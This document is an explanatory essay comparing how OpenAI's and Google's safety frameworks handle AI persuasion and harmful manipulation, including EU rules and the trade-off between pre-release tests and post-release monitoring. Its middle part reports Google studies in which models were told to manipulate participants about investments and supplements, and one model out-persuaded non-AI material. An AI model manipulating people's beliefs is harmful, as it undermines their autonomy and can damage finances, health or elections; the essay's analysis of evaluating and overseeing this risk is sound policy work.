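The first version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI published in 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It graded each of them on a scale from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework. The new version covers only severe harm, meaning that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A tracked risk also has to meet five criteria:

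- There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe.
- Nobody could have caused it in the same way, or at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't meet the criteria, but didn't go through them one by one. The last two are probably the hardest for propaganda to meet, because states ran large influence operations long before 2021, and voters in a working democracy can reverse a bad result at the next election. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and said it would continue to investigate influence operations that use its products.

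The change drew mixed reactions. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, who suggested that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI was assuming the danger would stay "mundane and reversible", which he doubted. Newer models have since persuaded people better than elite debaters did, which strengthens part of his case. But the evidence since then has not shown that a model can change the views of a whole population, let alone irreversibly.

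Google moved in the other direction five months later. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to result. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* keeps the threshold but calls it exploratory. It also gives two reasons against the most expensive security for such models: manipulation does harm more slowly than other dangers, and society can defend itself. The same version adds a set of lower warning levels, which do not cover manipulation.

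Google tests its models for harmful manipulation. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, in which researchers told models to manipulate participants on subjects such as investments and dietary supplements. Success in one area did not predict success in another, so results on investments are a poor basis for predicting a model's effect on an election. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found that the model manipulated people more effectively than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and that it did not reach the framework's threshold. These tests measure a model's effect on the person talking to it, not the effect of a campaign with hundreds of personas. King lists agents among the subjects that Google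 has yet to study.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject in response to European rules. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks they have to assess. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the code and a Californian law. The framework includes influence operations and election interference under harmful manipulation. It defines three levels of risk for cyberattacks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI prefers to monitor models after release instead of testing them beforehand, so the framework sets no level of persuasiveness at which OpenAI would withhold a model.

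OpenAI's reason is sensible, because a test before release can't show who will use a model or what accounts they control. But monitoring works only on models the company runs itself. A test before release would matter most for an open-weight model, since nobody can monitor it afterwards.

OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* applied the framework to a new model's hacking ability. In August, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that a new version was coming, prompted by cybersecurity, not persuasion. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. By 2 December, the Commission had not yet updated its separate guidelines for platforms during elections,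 with votes due in France and Poland in 2027.
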